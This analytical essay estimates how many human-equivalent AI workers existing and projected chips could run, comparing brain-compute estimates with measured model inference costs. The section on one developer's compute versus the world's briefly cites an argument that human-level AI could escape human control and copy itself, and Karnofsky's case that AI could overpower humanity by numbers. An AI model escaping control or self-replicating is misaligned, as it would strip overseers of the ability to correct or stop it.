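mean / median = e^(σ²/2)

where σ is the standard deviation of its natural logarithm. For the count, σ is 2.86, so the mean is about 60 times the median. This gives a mean of about 146 million brain-equivalents and a median of 2.4 million. There is only about an 8% chance that the true count is as high as the mean.

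An analyst who wants a figure that is as likely to be too high as too low should use the median. The mean is suited to estimating the expected value of something proportional to the number of workers. Few things would stay proportional up to billions of workers, since each extra worker would probably add less than the one before.

The mean is also very sensitive to the shape of the distribution. If B is spread evenly on a logarithmic scale between 10^13 and 10^17, with no chance of falling outside that range, the mean is only about 11 times the median. Most of the gap between 11 and the factor of 60 comes from the small chance that the brain needs less than 10^13 FLOP/s.

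### Using Carlsmith's probabilities

Carlsmith gave the range from 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s a 60% probability, far below the 90% assumed above. His probabilities are for brain-like models, and other software might need less compute, which would raise the worker counts.

| Brain FLOP/s | Probability | Brain-equivalents at peak | Brain-equivalents at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 10^13 | 15% | Over 2 billion | Over 200 million |
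| 10^13 to 10^15 | 30% | 20 million to 2 billion | 2 million to 200 million |
| 10^15 to 10^17 | 30% | 200,000 to 20 million | 20,000 to 2 million |
| 10^17 to 10^21 | 20% | 20 to 200,000 | 2 to 20,000 |
| Over 10^21 | 5% | Under 20 | Under 2 |

The median hardly changes. If the probability within each range is spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, the median estimate for the brain is about 2×10^15 FLOP/s, and the chips' peak compute equals that of about 9 million brains. Carlsmith put the median at around 10^15 FLOP/s.

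The extremes change much more. There is an 80% chance that B is between 10^13 and 10^21. This interval is twice as wide as the one assumed earlier, even though it contains less probability. The variance also depends on how far the two open-ended ranges extend. If each covers two orders of magnitude, B accounts for over 99% of the variance in the count.

The mean depends almost entirely on the first row, which covers the cases where Carlsmith put B below 10^13. If B is exactly 10^13 in all of those cases, the mean is about 430 million brain-equivalents at peak. If they are instead spread evenly on a logarithmic scale from 10^13 down to 10^11, the mean is 6.6 billion, and the first row accounts for 98% of it. Both assumptions are consistent with Carlsmith's numbers.

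His reasons for the first row don't establish how low it should extend. He wouldn't have been very surprised if neurons averaged less than one spike every ten seconds. He also thought that one FLOP might cover several spikes if only a neuron's firing rate mattered. For the highest figures, he allowed that the experts he trusted might be wrong. His probabilities were still shifting somewhat in the final stages of the project, so calculations that depend on their tails are especially fragile.

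### Which conclusions survive

An uncertain count can still answer a question if every plausible value gives the same answer. At 10% utilisation, the worked example gives 8.4×10^21 / B human-equivalent workers, where B is the brain's FLOP/s. For each of three groups of people, the table shows the highest B at which AI workers would equal the group in number.

| Group | People | Highest brain FLOP/s | Chance, 90% interval of 10^13 to 10^17 | Chance, Carlsmith's probabilities |
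|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff of the frontier AI labs | About 10,000 | 8.4×10^17 | 99% | 80% |
| Full-time workers in the United States | 135 million | 6.2×10^13 | 16% | 27% |
| World population | 8 billion | 10^12 | Under 1% | 8% |

The first group is the people who work on improving frontier models, and its size is a rough estimate. It matters because AI workers who outnumbered them might greatly speed up AI research. The world's chips could run at least eight times that many AI workers at every estimate of the brain's compute from 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s. This conclusion could still be wrong, since Carlsmith's probabilities leave a 20% chance that the brain needs too much compute for the chips to run that many. The labs would also need many of the chips for experiments.

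AI workers would outnumber full-time employees in the United States if a brain performs 10^13 FLOP/s, but not at 10^14, which gives only 84 million AI workers. Global AI compute may grow enough to settle the question before neuroscientists agree on the brain figure. At 10^15 FLOP/s per brain, compute would have to increase 16-fold for AI workers to outnumber those employees, which would take about three years if it grows 2.5-fold a year. At 10^17, it would take about eight years.

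At any estimate of brain FLOP/s in the usual range, the chips of spring 2026 could not support as many AI workers as there are people unless they ran far above 10% utilisation. The 8% in the last column also depends on spreading Carlsmith's lowest range down to 10^11 FLOP/s.

Counts for one company are less secure. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI used 1.74 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, with a 90% interval of 1.25 million to 2.19 million. At 10% utilisation, these chips could support 73 million workers if a brain takes 10^13 FLOP/s, 730,000 if it takes 10^15, and 7,300 if it takes 10^17. So OpenAI alone might not have matched even the 10,000 people at the frontier labs.

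### Published counts based on training compute

Some published counts start from the compute used to train the first human-level AI instead of from all the world's chips. The reasoning is that whoever trained the system could then run it on the same chips.

Holden Karnofsky made this argument in Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022). He wanted to show that AI systems could overpower humanity by sheer numbers, even if none of them was much more capable than a person. He concluded that the compute used to train the first human-level system could run several hundred million copies for about a year each. A footnote gives the calculation:

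10^30 FLOP to train / 10^14 FLOP/s to run = 10^16 seconds

That is about 317 million years of work by a single copy. Karnofsky adapted both inputs from Ajeya Cotra's "biological anchors" report, which uses brain estimates to forecast the compute needed to train transformative AI. He assumed the AI would arrive relatively early, around 2036.

Karnofsky's figure for running the AI was a tenth of Cotra's central estimate of 10^15 FLOP/s. At 10^15, the same training compute would run 32 million copies for a year, and at 10^17 it would run 320,000. Karnofsky's own count of several hundred million was about 6% of the world's working-age population of about 5 billion. At 10^15, the share would be 0.6%. He considered his count only a starting point, since the copies could earn money to rent more hardware.

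However, changing only the compute needed to run the AI may exaggerate the effect of B. Carlsmith notes that the compute needed to run a model and the compute needed to train it are related, because training involves running the model many times. If human-level AI takes ten times as much compute to run, it probably takes more to train too, and its developer would need more chips. Some of the uncertainty about B therefore cancels out in Karnofsky's method, but not in the worked example, where the number of chips is fixed.

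The number of copies that could run at once also depends on how long the training takes. If the company spread 10^30 FLOP over a year, its chips could run 317 million copies. If it finished in 100 days, it would need more chips, which could run nearly 1.2 billion copies. All the AI chips of spring 2026 would take more than a year and a half to perform 10^30 FLOP at peak, and about 16 years at 10% utilisation.

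Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, also starts from training compute. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, he writes that the resources used to train a powerful model could run millions of instances of it, based on cluster sizes projected for about 2027. Each instance would work at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. A million instances at 10 times human speed would do as much thinking as 10 million people, or 10 million brain-equivalents.

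### The 2024 projections and what happened next

In November 2024, participants in an AI safety course run by BlueDot Impact applied the brain method to future training runs. They began with Epoch AI's projections of the largest training run possible each year, and ran its code to extend them beyond 2030. They assumed each run would last 100 days, because companies rarely train a model for more than 180 days. Better chips and methods would make a longer run out of date. They divided each run's FLOP by the number of seconds in 100 days to get the FLOP/s the developer would need, then divided that by 10^15.

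The largest training run projected for 2025 was 2.43×10^26 FLOP, which implied 2.8×10^19 FLOP/s, or 28,125 brains' worth of AI. The projected count rose to 449,000 in 2027 and 22 million in 2030. Growth slowed from about four times a year to about 1.6 times after 2030, when electricity supply was projected to limit the size of training runs. The last two rows of the original table are labelled 2034 and 2035 but use the compute projected for 2033 and 2034, so their counts of 88 million and 139 million belong to 2033 and 2034.

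The method underestimated how much compute one developer would have in 2025. At year-end, OpenAI's chips had a peak of about 1.7×10^21 FLOP/s, roughly 60 times the projection. Part of this difference arises because the projection was based on the size of a training run, which measures delivered FLOP, not peak. At 10% utilisation, OpenAI's chips would match 174,000 brains at 10^15 FLOP/s each, which is still six times the projected 28,125 and a level the projections did not reach until 2027.

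A developer's largest training run uses only part of its compute. About half of OpenAI's compute went to serving its products in 2025. Epoch AI estimates that most of the compute OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went to research and experiments, not final training runs. The course participants accounted for the split between training and inference by suggesting that a company could double its count if it stopped training, but they didn't account for the experiments.

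They also averaged the counts from this and three other methods across all the years they considered, and got 2.8 billion. Leaving out the ten highest and ten lowest figures reduced the average to 61 million because, as with the mean and the median, a few very large numbers had dominated it.

### One developer's compute or the world's

Steven Byrnes, who had earlier criticised Dettmers's brain estimate, accepted that a count could start from one developer's training compute, but he thought the course participants should have stressed this assumption more. He argued that in many situations the relevant number is how many AI workers most of the world's compute could run, because human-level AI could spread beyond its developer's chips. Someone could steal or leak the model, and people everywhere would run it. The AI could also escape human control and copy itself, or other companies could develop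 their own versions within months.

Byrnes also argued that the developer could rent more chips. If its AI could do any remote job, the company could earn more from each chip than any other customer, so it would outbid them all and could use the profits to rent more. Two companies with such AI would bid against each other, but the chips would run AI workers whichever won. Byrnes preferred to divide all the world's computing power, including home computers, by 10^14 FLOP/s. Dividing the computing power of only the AI chips of spring 2026 by the same figure gives 200 million brain-equivalents at peak.

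The course participants had expected competition to limit how many chips one developer could get, and thought a government might keep the AI on its own secure hardware. In reply to Byrnes, they agreed a developer would gain access to more compute, but they weren't sure how quickly, since long-term contracts would tie up some of the chips. They suggested multiplying the count by two or three if several developers succeeded. Byrnes accepted that a cautious government or company might refuse to use outside servers, but he expected this to delay the spread by only a few months.

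The number of workers depends heavily on whose compute is counted. By Epoch AI's median estimates, the five developers with the most compute used a total of about 6.1 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. The world had 12 million to 16 million in operation. Counting the whole world instead of OpenAI alone multiplies the number of workers by seven to nine. The increase is much larger when the starting point is the compute inferred from one training run, because at 10% utilisation the world's operating chips delivered 40 to 60 times the FLOP/s that the 2024 projection implied for a developer in 2025.

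These factors are separate from the 96% calculation, which takes the world's chips as given. Measuring chips more accurately can't reduce them, because they depend on who would control human-level AI and how fast it would spread.

The chip market has since begun to move in the direction Byrnes described. Anthropic's revenue grew very quickly in early 2026, and it agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1 data centre, which has about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of Colossus 2. Josh You reports that Anthropic will pay up to $15 billion a year. He thinks demand from Anthropic and OpenAI is the most likely reason the price of renting AI chips rose about 30%.

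So far, the shift is taking years. You estimated that the two companies together used 15% to 20% of the world's operating AI compute at the end of 2025. If they started with 20% and their compute grew a third faster than the world's, they would have 40% after two and a half years and about 80% within five. A company with human-level AI could probably raise money faster than Anthropic or OpenAI can today, but it would still have to wait for other customers' contracts to end or pay those customers to leave early.

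## Whether a brain estimate can stand for a trained model

Dividing global AI compute by the brain's FLOP/s gives the number of human-equivalent AI workers only if a human-level AI would need about as many FLOP/s as a brain. Brain estimates can't establish this because they come from studying synapses, retinas and the brain's energy supply, and a trained human-level model may work quite differently.

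To count copies of a particular AI, we need the FLOP/s that this AI uses when it works at a person's speed. If we call that R, the formula becomes

N = C × s × u / R

The brain method divides global AI compute by B, the brain's estimated FLOP/s, instead of R, the FLOP/s a trained model needs to do one person's work. If R is ten times B, the method counts ten times too many workers, even if B is exactly right for the brain.

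### What "equivalent" can mean

Someone who calls a brain equivalent to 10^15 FLOP/s might mean that 10^15 FLOP/s is enough to match the brain, that anything less would not be enough, or that a future AI will use that much. Carlsmith's analogy of a builder who has seen one bridge made of 100,000 bricks helps separate these claims.

| Claim about 10^15 FLOP/s | The same claim about bricks | What dividing the chips by it gives |
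|---|---|---|
| It is enough, with the right software | 100,000 bricks are enough for a bridge | A minimum for how many workers the chips could run with that software |
| It is the least that any software could manage with | No bridge can use fewer than 100,000 | The most workers that any software would allow |
| It is what a particular AI will use | The next builder will use 100,000 | The number of copies of that AI |

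In his report for Open Philanthropy, Carlsmith asks how much computing power would be enough to do what the brain does. His evidence supports only the claim that 10^15 FLOP/s is enough. In the summary published by Coefficient Giving, he notes that showing an amount is enough is generally easier than showing it is necessary. One working design would prove that 10^15 FLOP/s is enough, but proving it necessary would require ruling out every more efficient program.

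He also set aside the question of how anyone would produce the software. He estimated how much compute would be enough in principle, without assuming that any known training method would find a program efficient enough to run on it. A trained model might therefore need more compute than he estimated.

Carlsmith doubts that any single number of FLOP/s is equivalent to the brain. Nobody can give such a number without first deciding what the comparison is for. He sorts the possible meanings of "equivalent" into four groups and finds problems with all of them.

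### A lower bound that depends on software

If 10^15 FLOP/s is enough to match a brain, the most efficient software that does so needs 10^15 or less. The chips of spring 2026, running at peak, could then run at least 20 million copies of that software, or 200 million if it needed only 10^14. So if B is enough compute to match a brain, C / B is a lower bound on the number of workers the hardware could support.

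The bound is only as reliable as the claim that B is enough. By Carlsmith's probabilities for brain-like models, a bound of 20 million brain-equivalents has a 45% chance of holding, a bound of 200,000 has a 75% chance, and a bound of 20 has a 95% chance.

The bound also applies only once someone has software efficient enough to match the estimate. Suppose that 10^15 FLOP/s is enough in principle but the first human-level AI uses 10^17. The world's chips could then run only 200,000 copies, a hundredth of the supposed minimum of 20 million, because nobody would yet know how to write or train a program that needs only 10^15.

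Enough chips to run a program may not be enough to train it. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero, for example, learned Go by playing about 5 million games.

### Reasons to divide by a brain

Grace chose the brain because it is the one working example of general intelligence. According to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, the idea that an AI as smart as a human might need similar computing capacity was an intuitively compelling guess, made when there was no obvious way to know the real requirement. But one example gives little reason to expect R to equal B, because the first AI to work may be much less efficient than the brain, and later ones may be much more efficient.

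The brain estimate also doesn't depend on today's models. An analyst who counts workers by measuring a current language model has to assume that human-level AI will need about as much compute to run. If human-level AI has a very different design, that measurement could be badly misleading, while the brain estimate would be no less accurate than before. But an analyst who relies on the brain alone ignores what engineers have learned from building models.

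The method is most convincing for AI that works like a brain. For software that copies an individual brain, R is by definition the compute needed to simulate that brain in enough detail, probably 10^18 FLOP/s or more. For AI that uses the brain's methods without copying a particular brain, Carlsmith's range is a better starting point.

### Byrnes's case for 10^14

Steven Byrnes, who wanted to divide the world's computing power by 10^14 FLOP/s, expects human-level AI to be brain-like rather than a language model. If he is right, the compute needed to run language models is mostly irrelevant, and the brain is a better guide to how much compute human-level AI will need.

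Byrnes starts with Carlsmith's estimate that 10^13 to 10^15 spikes arrive at synapses each second, and lowers the top of this range to 10^14. He argues that a program wouldn't need much arithmetic for each spike, because it wouldn't have to imitate the brain neuron by neuron. For instance, the brain may represent an idea by activating a small, scattered set of neurons, but a program could use a serial number instead. Neurons in the cortex also form columns of about 100 closely connected cells, and a programmer might replace a whole column with one function. A chip can also do many things in one step that slow biological neurons can't. Byrnes therefore considers 10^14 FLOP/s a very conservative upper limit, which is close to what a single high-end gaming graphics card can do.

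He checked this against GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. He guessed that running GPT-3 twice takes about a tenth of the FLOP that the brain's language areas use in 0.3 seconds, and that the two do roughly the same amount of thinking. If so, the brain doesn't get more thinking out of each FLOP than a language model does. Other reasonable inputs make the two FLOP counts about equal, so the comparison is no evidence that the brain is much more efficient.

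Critics accept his spike count but object that today's chips would spend most of their time multiplying by zero. Filling in the missing connections between neurons with zeros would give perhaps 10^15 synapses, and updating them all 100 times a second would take 10^17 FLOP/s. That reduces the worked example from 200 million brain-equivalents to 200,000.

Memory could be a problem even without the zeros. A program that reads one byte for each of 10^14 operations a second needs about 100 times the memory speed of that gaming card. If all the compute had the card's ratio of memory speed to arithmetic, the 200 million would fall to 2 million. Operators of language models avoid much of this reading by serving many users with one set of weights. Copies of a brain-like AI could do the same only while their weights stayed identical. If each copy learned from its own work, the weights would diverge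 and the chip would have to read each set separately, unless the differences were small enough to store apart from the shared weights.

Byrnes and his critics mostly disagree about software. His 10^14 is for an efficient program that does what the brain does, while their 10^17 is for one that copies the brain's wiring. So his figure is another estimate of what would be enough with the right software, and the first brain-like AI could easily need more. His premise has also become harder to defend as language models have improved far beyond GPT-3. If a language model reaches human level first, 10^14 could be roughly right only by coincidence.

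### Cotra's adjustment

Ajeya Cotra's *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020) explicitly addresses the gap between B and R. The report forecasts the compute needed to train transformative AI (TAI), meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. To make that forecast, Cotra first had to estimate how much compute the model would take to run.

Her central estimate for the model was 10^16 FLOP/s, ten times her central estimate for the brain. She added the factor of ten because neural networks in 2020 seemed to her cruder than the brain, and a cruder design needs more computation to do the same thing. She measured the model's compute in FLOP per subjective second, where a subjective second is the time the model takes to process as much data as a person does in a second. This way, a model running at ten times human speed wouldn't appear to need ten times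 the compute.

Using 10^16 FLOP/s cuts the worked example's count from 20 million to 2 million. It cuts Karnofsky's count, which assumed 10^14, from several hundred million copies to about 3.2 million.

Cotra then estimated how many parameters the model would have. Typical networks did between 1 and 100 FLOP per parameter each time they ran. She expected a transformative model to run between 0.1 and 10 times a second, partly because people speak about 2.5 words a second and react to events in 0.1 to 0.25 seconds. Multiplying the two ranges gives 0.1 to 1,000 FLOP per parameter per second. She used about 30, so a model running at 10^16 FLOP/s would have around 3×10^14 parameters. That is close to the number of synapses in the brain and 300 times the number of parameters in Kimi K2.6.

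Her median estimate of the compute needed to train the model ranged from 10^31 to 10^38 FLOP, depending on how long the model had to wait to learn whether it had done a task well. At 10% utilisation, the chips of spring 2026 would need about 160 years to perform even 10^31 FLOP. Her estimates assume the methods of 2020, and later methods need less compute. But the figures show how hardware that could run millions of copies of a model might be unable to train it.

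The factor of ten is the weakest part of her chain from B to R. It was an impression of the networks of 2020, so the right factor for an AI built in 2030 could be one, or a tenth. Nobody could measure the factor without a human-level AI to compare with the brain.

### Differences between brains and trained models

For skills with abundant data, trained models may need fewer FLOP/s than a brain, which would raise the count of human-equivalent workers. A brain has plenty of synapses but only a few decades to learn, and a large network can learn more from each example than a small one. AI companies have plenty of text and pay for computation every time a model runs, so they have a reason to train a smaller network on more data. GPT-3 was trained on hundreds of times as much language as a person encounters. The case for a smaller network is weaker for skills with little data, such as managing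 a five-year project, where a company may need a network as large as the brain's or larger.

Brains also use some of their computation for tasks that aren't part of office work, such as regulating digestion and balance. Excluding that computation would raise the count of workers, but probably not by much compared with the uncertainty in B. If it made up half of the brain's total, the count would only double.

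Carlsmith's brain figure includes learning, whereas a company usually keeps a model's weights fixed after releasing it. If learning takes about a third of the brain's computation, a model that doesn't learn could run on two thirds as much, and the count would rise by half. But people get better at their jobs, and an employer would expect an AI worker to remember last month's decisions. A model with fixed weights can do this by rereading its notes, but that takes a lot of compute. Epoch AI estimates that long inputs cut the total output of Nvidia's racks by a factor of 40, so fixed weights could lower the count far more than they raise it.

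R also depends on the task, because models are far better than people at some tasks and worse at others. This unevenness lowers the count of workers for whole jobs and can greatly raise it for separate tasks. Suppose an AI can do nine of a job's ten equally long tasks at human speed with 10^13 FLOP/s, but needs 10^17 for the tenth. The average is about 10^16, so the chips of spring 2026 could run 2 million such workers at peak. Someone who had tested only the nine easy tasks would have expected 2 billion. If the AI can't do the tenth task at all, the number of complete workers is zero, although the AI could still do most of the job and leave the rest to people.

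Developers can also get better answers by using more computation. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) discusses an argument by the philosopher Toby Ord that training models to reason helps largely because it lets them make good use of longer outputs. In OpenAI's published chart for its o1 model, using 100 times as much computation per problem raised the score on a mathematics competition from about 20% to about 80%. So R depends on how good the work has to be, even for one model and one task.

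This probably lowers the count when human-level AI first arrives, because the most capable systems tend to be expensive to run. OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task running its o3 model at high effort on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) found that the cost of running the best available model on three benchmarks rose by a factor of 3 to 18 each year. If a developer reached human level by running a 10^15 FLOP/s model for 100 times as long on every task, the worked example would support 200,000 workers instead of 20 million.

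### Software improves while the brain figure stays the same

The cost of a given level of performance falls quickly after a model first reaches it. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) summarises Epoch AI's measurements of the lowest price of reaching given scores on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill. That price fell about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. On one PhD-level science exam, a score of 75% cost 30 cents a question with a version of OpenAI's o3 in January 2025. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for 0.04 cents a question.

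Prices fell by a factor of 7 to 10 a year for games and 16 to 19 a year for mathematics. The price of a newly reached score at first falls at a rate of 75 times a year, slowing to 4.7 times a year after two years. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies may briefly charge extra for a new level of performance until competitors catch up.

A price can fall without any reduction in computation:

price of a task = FLOP per task × cost per FLOP × markup

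Only a fall in FLOP per task reduces R. Prices can also fall because cheaper chips lower the cost per FLOP, competition lowers the markup, or companies accept losses.

Gundlach and colleagues tried to separate these causes using prices from April 2024 to November 2025. They looked at models with a better score or a lower price than any earlier model. They used only open-weight models to remove the effect of falling markups, because any company can run these models and they therefore face more competition. They then divided out the yearly improvement in hardware prices.

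| Yearly fall in price at a fixed score | Science questions | Mathematics problems |
|---|---|---|
| All models | 5.3-fold | 11.7-fold |
| Open-weight models only | 4.6-fold | 4.7-fold |
| Open-weight models, after adjusting for hardware | 3.2-fold | 3.3-fold |

They attribute the remaining threefold fall to better algorithms. The 90% intervals are wide, about 1.5-fold to 7-fold for science and 1.4-fold to 8-fold for mathematics. The result also depends on tracking only the best-value models. Among all open-weight models, the price of a given science score fell just 1.2-fold a year, less than would be expected from cheaper hardware alone.

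The hardware adjustment is a smaller source of doubt. Gundlach and colleagues divided by 1.43 to account for a 30% yearly fall in hardware cost, but the title of the Epoch AI study they cite gives a 30% yearly rise in performance per dollar, a factor of 1.3. Epoch AI has also found that Nvidia's GB300 is about 37 times as cost-effective as its 2016 P100, an improvement of roughly 1.5 times per year. With any of these figures, hardware improvement leaves most of the price fall unexplained.

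Applying the same corrections to the 13-fold yearly fall gives a rough estimate of how much came from better software. Dividing by 1.3 to 1.5 to account for hardware leaves 9 to 10. In Gundlach and colleagues' data, prices fell 1.15 times as fast for all models as for open-weight ones on science questions, and 2.5 times as fast on mathematics. Dividing by those ratios as well leaves a yearly fall of perhaps 3.5-fold to 9-fold, although the two studies cover different periods and benchmarks.

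Some of that is still not a reduction in FLOP. Better memory management, for example, lets a chip serve more users at once without changing the arithmetic each answer needs. This raises u in the formula but doesn't change R. Raising u or lowering R would each increase the number of workers, so an analyst who has already allowed for rising utilisation shouldn't count the same improvement again.

Token counts reflect the computation more directly. Epoch AI reports that in April 2025, o4-mini used about 43 million tokens to score roughly 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. By December, GPT-5.2 needed only 5 million. Token use fell almost ninefold, but the cost fell only threefold because each GPT-5.2 token cost about three times as much. If the higher price reflected a larger model, the FLOP per task fell much less than token use did.

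Broader price indexes show slower declines. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) combines 21,024 list prices with benchmark scores and estimates that the price per token at constant capability fell about 40% a year, or 1.7-fold, from January 2025 to July 2026, with a 95% interval of roughly 10% to 59%. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) gives more weight to heavily used models and finds a fall of 71% a year, or about 3.4-fold. Neither estimate accounts for newer models using more or fewer tokens per task. Zhu also tried to measure the price of a completed task. The data didn't establish a decline, but they covered only 14 of the 87 models on Epoch AI's cost frontier and couldn't be used to test Epoch's 13-fold figure.

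Someone trying to run as many AI workers as possible would choose the cheapest model that could do the job, so tracking the cheapest model, as Epoch AI does, suits the worker count better than averaging over all models on sale. But the cheapest model may only be good at benchmarks. Developers often make small models by training them to imitate larger ones' outputs, and Epoch AI warns that such models tend to do unusually well on benchmarks but fail more easily elsewhere. If an employer had to pay for a larger model to get reliable work, R would fall more slowly than the benchmark prices suggest.

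Even a threefold annual fall in the compute needed to run each copy would change the count quickly. Suppose the first human-level AI had arrived in spring 2026 and needed 10^17 FLOP/s. The world's AI chips at that date could have run 200,000 copies at peak performance. If software improved threefold a year, the same chips could run about 16 million copies after four years and 146 million after six. Dividing by a brain estimate of 10^15 FLOP/s would give 20 million throughout, which is 100 times too many at the start and about a seventh of the correct number after six years.

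The error is larger in forecasts that let the number of chips grow but keep B fixed, as Grace's fifty-year projection did. If installed compute grows 2.5-fold a year, the forecast number of workers rises about 16-fold in three years. If software also improved threefold a year, the number would rise more than 400-fold. Software can't improve at that rate indefinitely. Epoch AI expects that models below some size will be too small to have strong general abilities however they are trained, but nobody knows whether that size corresponds to more or fewer FLOP/s than a brain.

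## Comparing the count with what running models use

Engineers can measure how much computation an existing AI model uses, so a count based on one doesn't need a brain estimate. The FLOP/s the model needs to do one person's work is

R = FLOP per token × tokens per second of human work

The first number depends mainly on the model's size. Reasonable estimates of the second differ by a factor of more than 30.

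### FLOP/s for one worker

In October 2025 Epoch AI estimated both numbers for GPT-5, then OpenAI's newest major model. It estimated that GPT-5 has 50 billion to 300 billion active parameters. At 2 FLOP per active parameter, the model uses 10^11 to 6×10^11 FLOP per token.

For the second number, Epoch AI first used the speed of human thought, which it took to be about 380 words a minute. Counting only the words people speak or write would leave out most of their thinking. An eight-hour day at that speed comes to about 240,000 tokens, or 8.3 a second. GPT-5 would need about 8×10^11 to 5×10^12 FLOP/s to generate tokens at that rate.

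AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario about the arrival of superhuman AI, assumes that people think somewhat faster than Epoch AI does. It treats 500 words a second as 50 times human thinking speed, which puts human speed at 10 words a second. Using that figure instead of Epoch AI's would multiply R by 1.6.

A model may need more tokens than a person to do the same job, so Epoch AI also looked at completed tasks. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, gives them software tasks and compares the results with how long people take. GPT-5 typically used 100,000 to 1 million tokens on a task that took a person an hour. To finish in an hour, GPT-5 would have to process 28 to 280 tokens a second, which takes about 3×10^12 to 1.7×10^14 FLOP/s.

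The table applies these figures to the worked example, in which the chips of spring 2026 deliver 2×10^21 FLOP/s at 10% utilisation. The last column converts nonstop running into 40-hour weeks.

| Basis | FLOP/s per worker | Human-equivalent workers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 at the speed of human thought | 8×10^11 to 5×10^12 | 1.7 billion to 10 billion |
| GPT-5 on hour-long software tasks | 3×10^12 to 1.7×10^14 | 50 million to 3 billion |
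| Brain estimates | 10^13 to 10^17 | 84,000 to 840 million |

Both GPT-5 ranges are entirely below the middle brain estimate of 10^15 FLOP/s. For the tasks that GPT-5 could do, dividing by 10^15 would therefore undercount workers by a factor of 6 to 1,200. This doesn't show that 10^15 is too high for the brain, because GPT-5 could not do everything a brain does.

The rule of 2 FLOP per active parameter also leaves out attention, the step in which a model relates each token to the earlier ones. Epoch AI's calculations for Kimi K2.6 imply that, after about 8,500 tokens of text, attention takes roughly as much arithmetic per new token as the weights do. The arithmetic for attention grows in proportion to the length of the text, so after 128,000 tokens it would be about 15 times that for the weights, or around 10^12 FLOP per token. Writing at the speed of human thought would then take nearly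 10^13 FLOP/s, even though Kimi K2.6 has only 32 billion active parameters. Kimi K2.6 does extra arithmetic to save memory, so attention may add less in other models.

Long inputs reduce the number of workers even more once memory limits are included. Epoch AI estimated the output of all the GB200s and GB300s sold by the end of 2025. If a person thinks at 8.3 tokens a second, that output would match the thinking speed of 2.4 billion people with inputs of 8,000 tokens, 720 million with 25,000 and 60 million with 128,000. A coding agent's average input is close to 25,000 tokens, but long coding sessions often go well past 128,000.

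### Epoch AI's count for OpenAI

Epoch AI used its estimates for GPT-5 to calculate how many workers OpenAI could deploy. It inferred from press reports that OpenAI had about 1.1 million H100-equivalents, with a 90% interval of 800,000 to 1.4 million. About 480,000 of these, or 44%, were available for inference. Epoch AI estimated that they would deliver about 10^25 FLOP a day, roughly 12% of their 8-bit peak.

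Epoch AI's later estimates support the figure of 1.1 million. They were 386,000 for the end of 2024 and 1.7 million for the end of 2025, and a constant growth rate between those dates would give about 1.2 million in early October 2025.

At 10^11 to 6×10^11 FLOP per token, 10^25 FLOP a day is enough for 17 trillion to 100 trillion tokens. Epoch AI gives the range as around 10 trillion to 100 trillion. To check this against usage, it projected that ChatGPT was sending about 4 billion messages a day and assumed an average of 4,000 tokens each. Adding a quarter for software developers who pay to use the models directly gives 20 trillion tokens a day. Epoch AI combined the compute and usage estimates and got a median of 19 trillion.

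Dividing 19 trillion tokens by the 240,000 in a human day gives about 80 million workers. On the software tasks, matching eight hours of human work takes 800,000 to 8 million tokens, so OpenAI could deploy only 2.4 million to 24 million workers. Epoch AI's combined median was 7 million, with a 90% interval of 400,000 to about 300 million. The median is close to the middle of the software-task range, so the 80 million count seems to have affected mainly the top of the interval.

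These workers have eight-hour days but no weekends. In 40-hour weeks, the same computation would match nearly 10 million people.

Even the low end of the interval is 40 times the roughly 10,000 people who work at frontier AI labs. The brain method could not establish that OpenAI alone had even 10,000 AI workers, since a brain estimate of 10^17 FLOP/s gave it fewer. But AI workers could replace the labs' staff only in the parts of AI research that the models can do.

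### The factor of 500

Epoch AI compared its estimate of 7 million with the brain method, which gave 116,000 brains for the same compute at 10^15 FLOP/s each. It rounded this to 100,000 and called it around 500 times smaller than its own estimate, although 7 million is only 70 times 100,000.

Epoch AI may have based the factor of 500 on an earlier, higher median and forgotten to update the comparison when it lowered the median. According to a library entry for the post, dated 3 October 2025, the summary said that OpenAI could deploy "tens of millions of digital workers". A median of 50 million would fit both that summary and the factor of 500, but the entry doesn't give the earlier median.

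The factor of 70 is also too high, because the 116,000 brains run 24 hours a day, while the workers in Epoch AI's estimate work eight. The brains would do the work of about 350,000 people working eight-hour days, and 7 million is 20 times that.

The brain estimate that would make the two methods agree is

10^25 / (7×10^6 workers × 28,800 seconds) ≈ 5×10^13 FLOP/s

This figure is in the lower half of the usual range for the brain, and is half of the 10^14 FLOP/s that Byrnes prefers. The ends of Epoch AI's interval imply about 10^12 and 9×10^14 FLOP/s. That range probably overstates the uncertainty about how much compute one worker needs, because the interval also covers uncertainty about how much compute OpenAI had.

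The median of 5×10^13 may be somewhat high. If OpenAI's chips produced 19 trillion tokens from 10^25 FLOP, each token took about 5×10^11 FLOP, near the top of the range for GPT-5. A model in the middle of that range would have needed half the compute to produce the same tokens, which would lower the figure per worker to about 2.5×10^13.

### The agents that chips shipped through 2027 could run

Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, estimated how many AI agents could run on chips made from 2025 to 2027. They projected shipments of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory next to an AI chip's processor, because its supply limits how many AI chips companies can make. They then calculated how many GB300s that memory would be enough for and multiplied by the number of agents one GB300 can run.

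The chips could run 33 million to 171 million frontier-model agents at once, according to Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*. An agent is one continuously running session of a model like those behind the coding tools Claude Code and OpenAI Codex. Running nonstop, these agents would work as many hours a week as about 140 million to 720 million full-time employees.

Much of the range comes from differences between models. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, gives 30 to 60 million agents for Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026. The same chips could run 1.9 billion agents using DeepSeek V4 Pro, a cheaper Chinese model that anyone can download.

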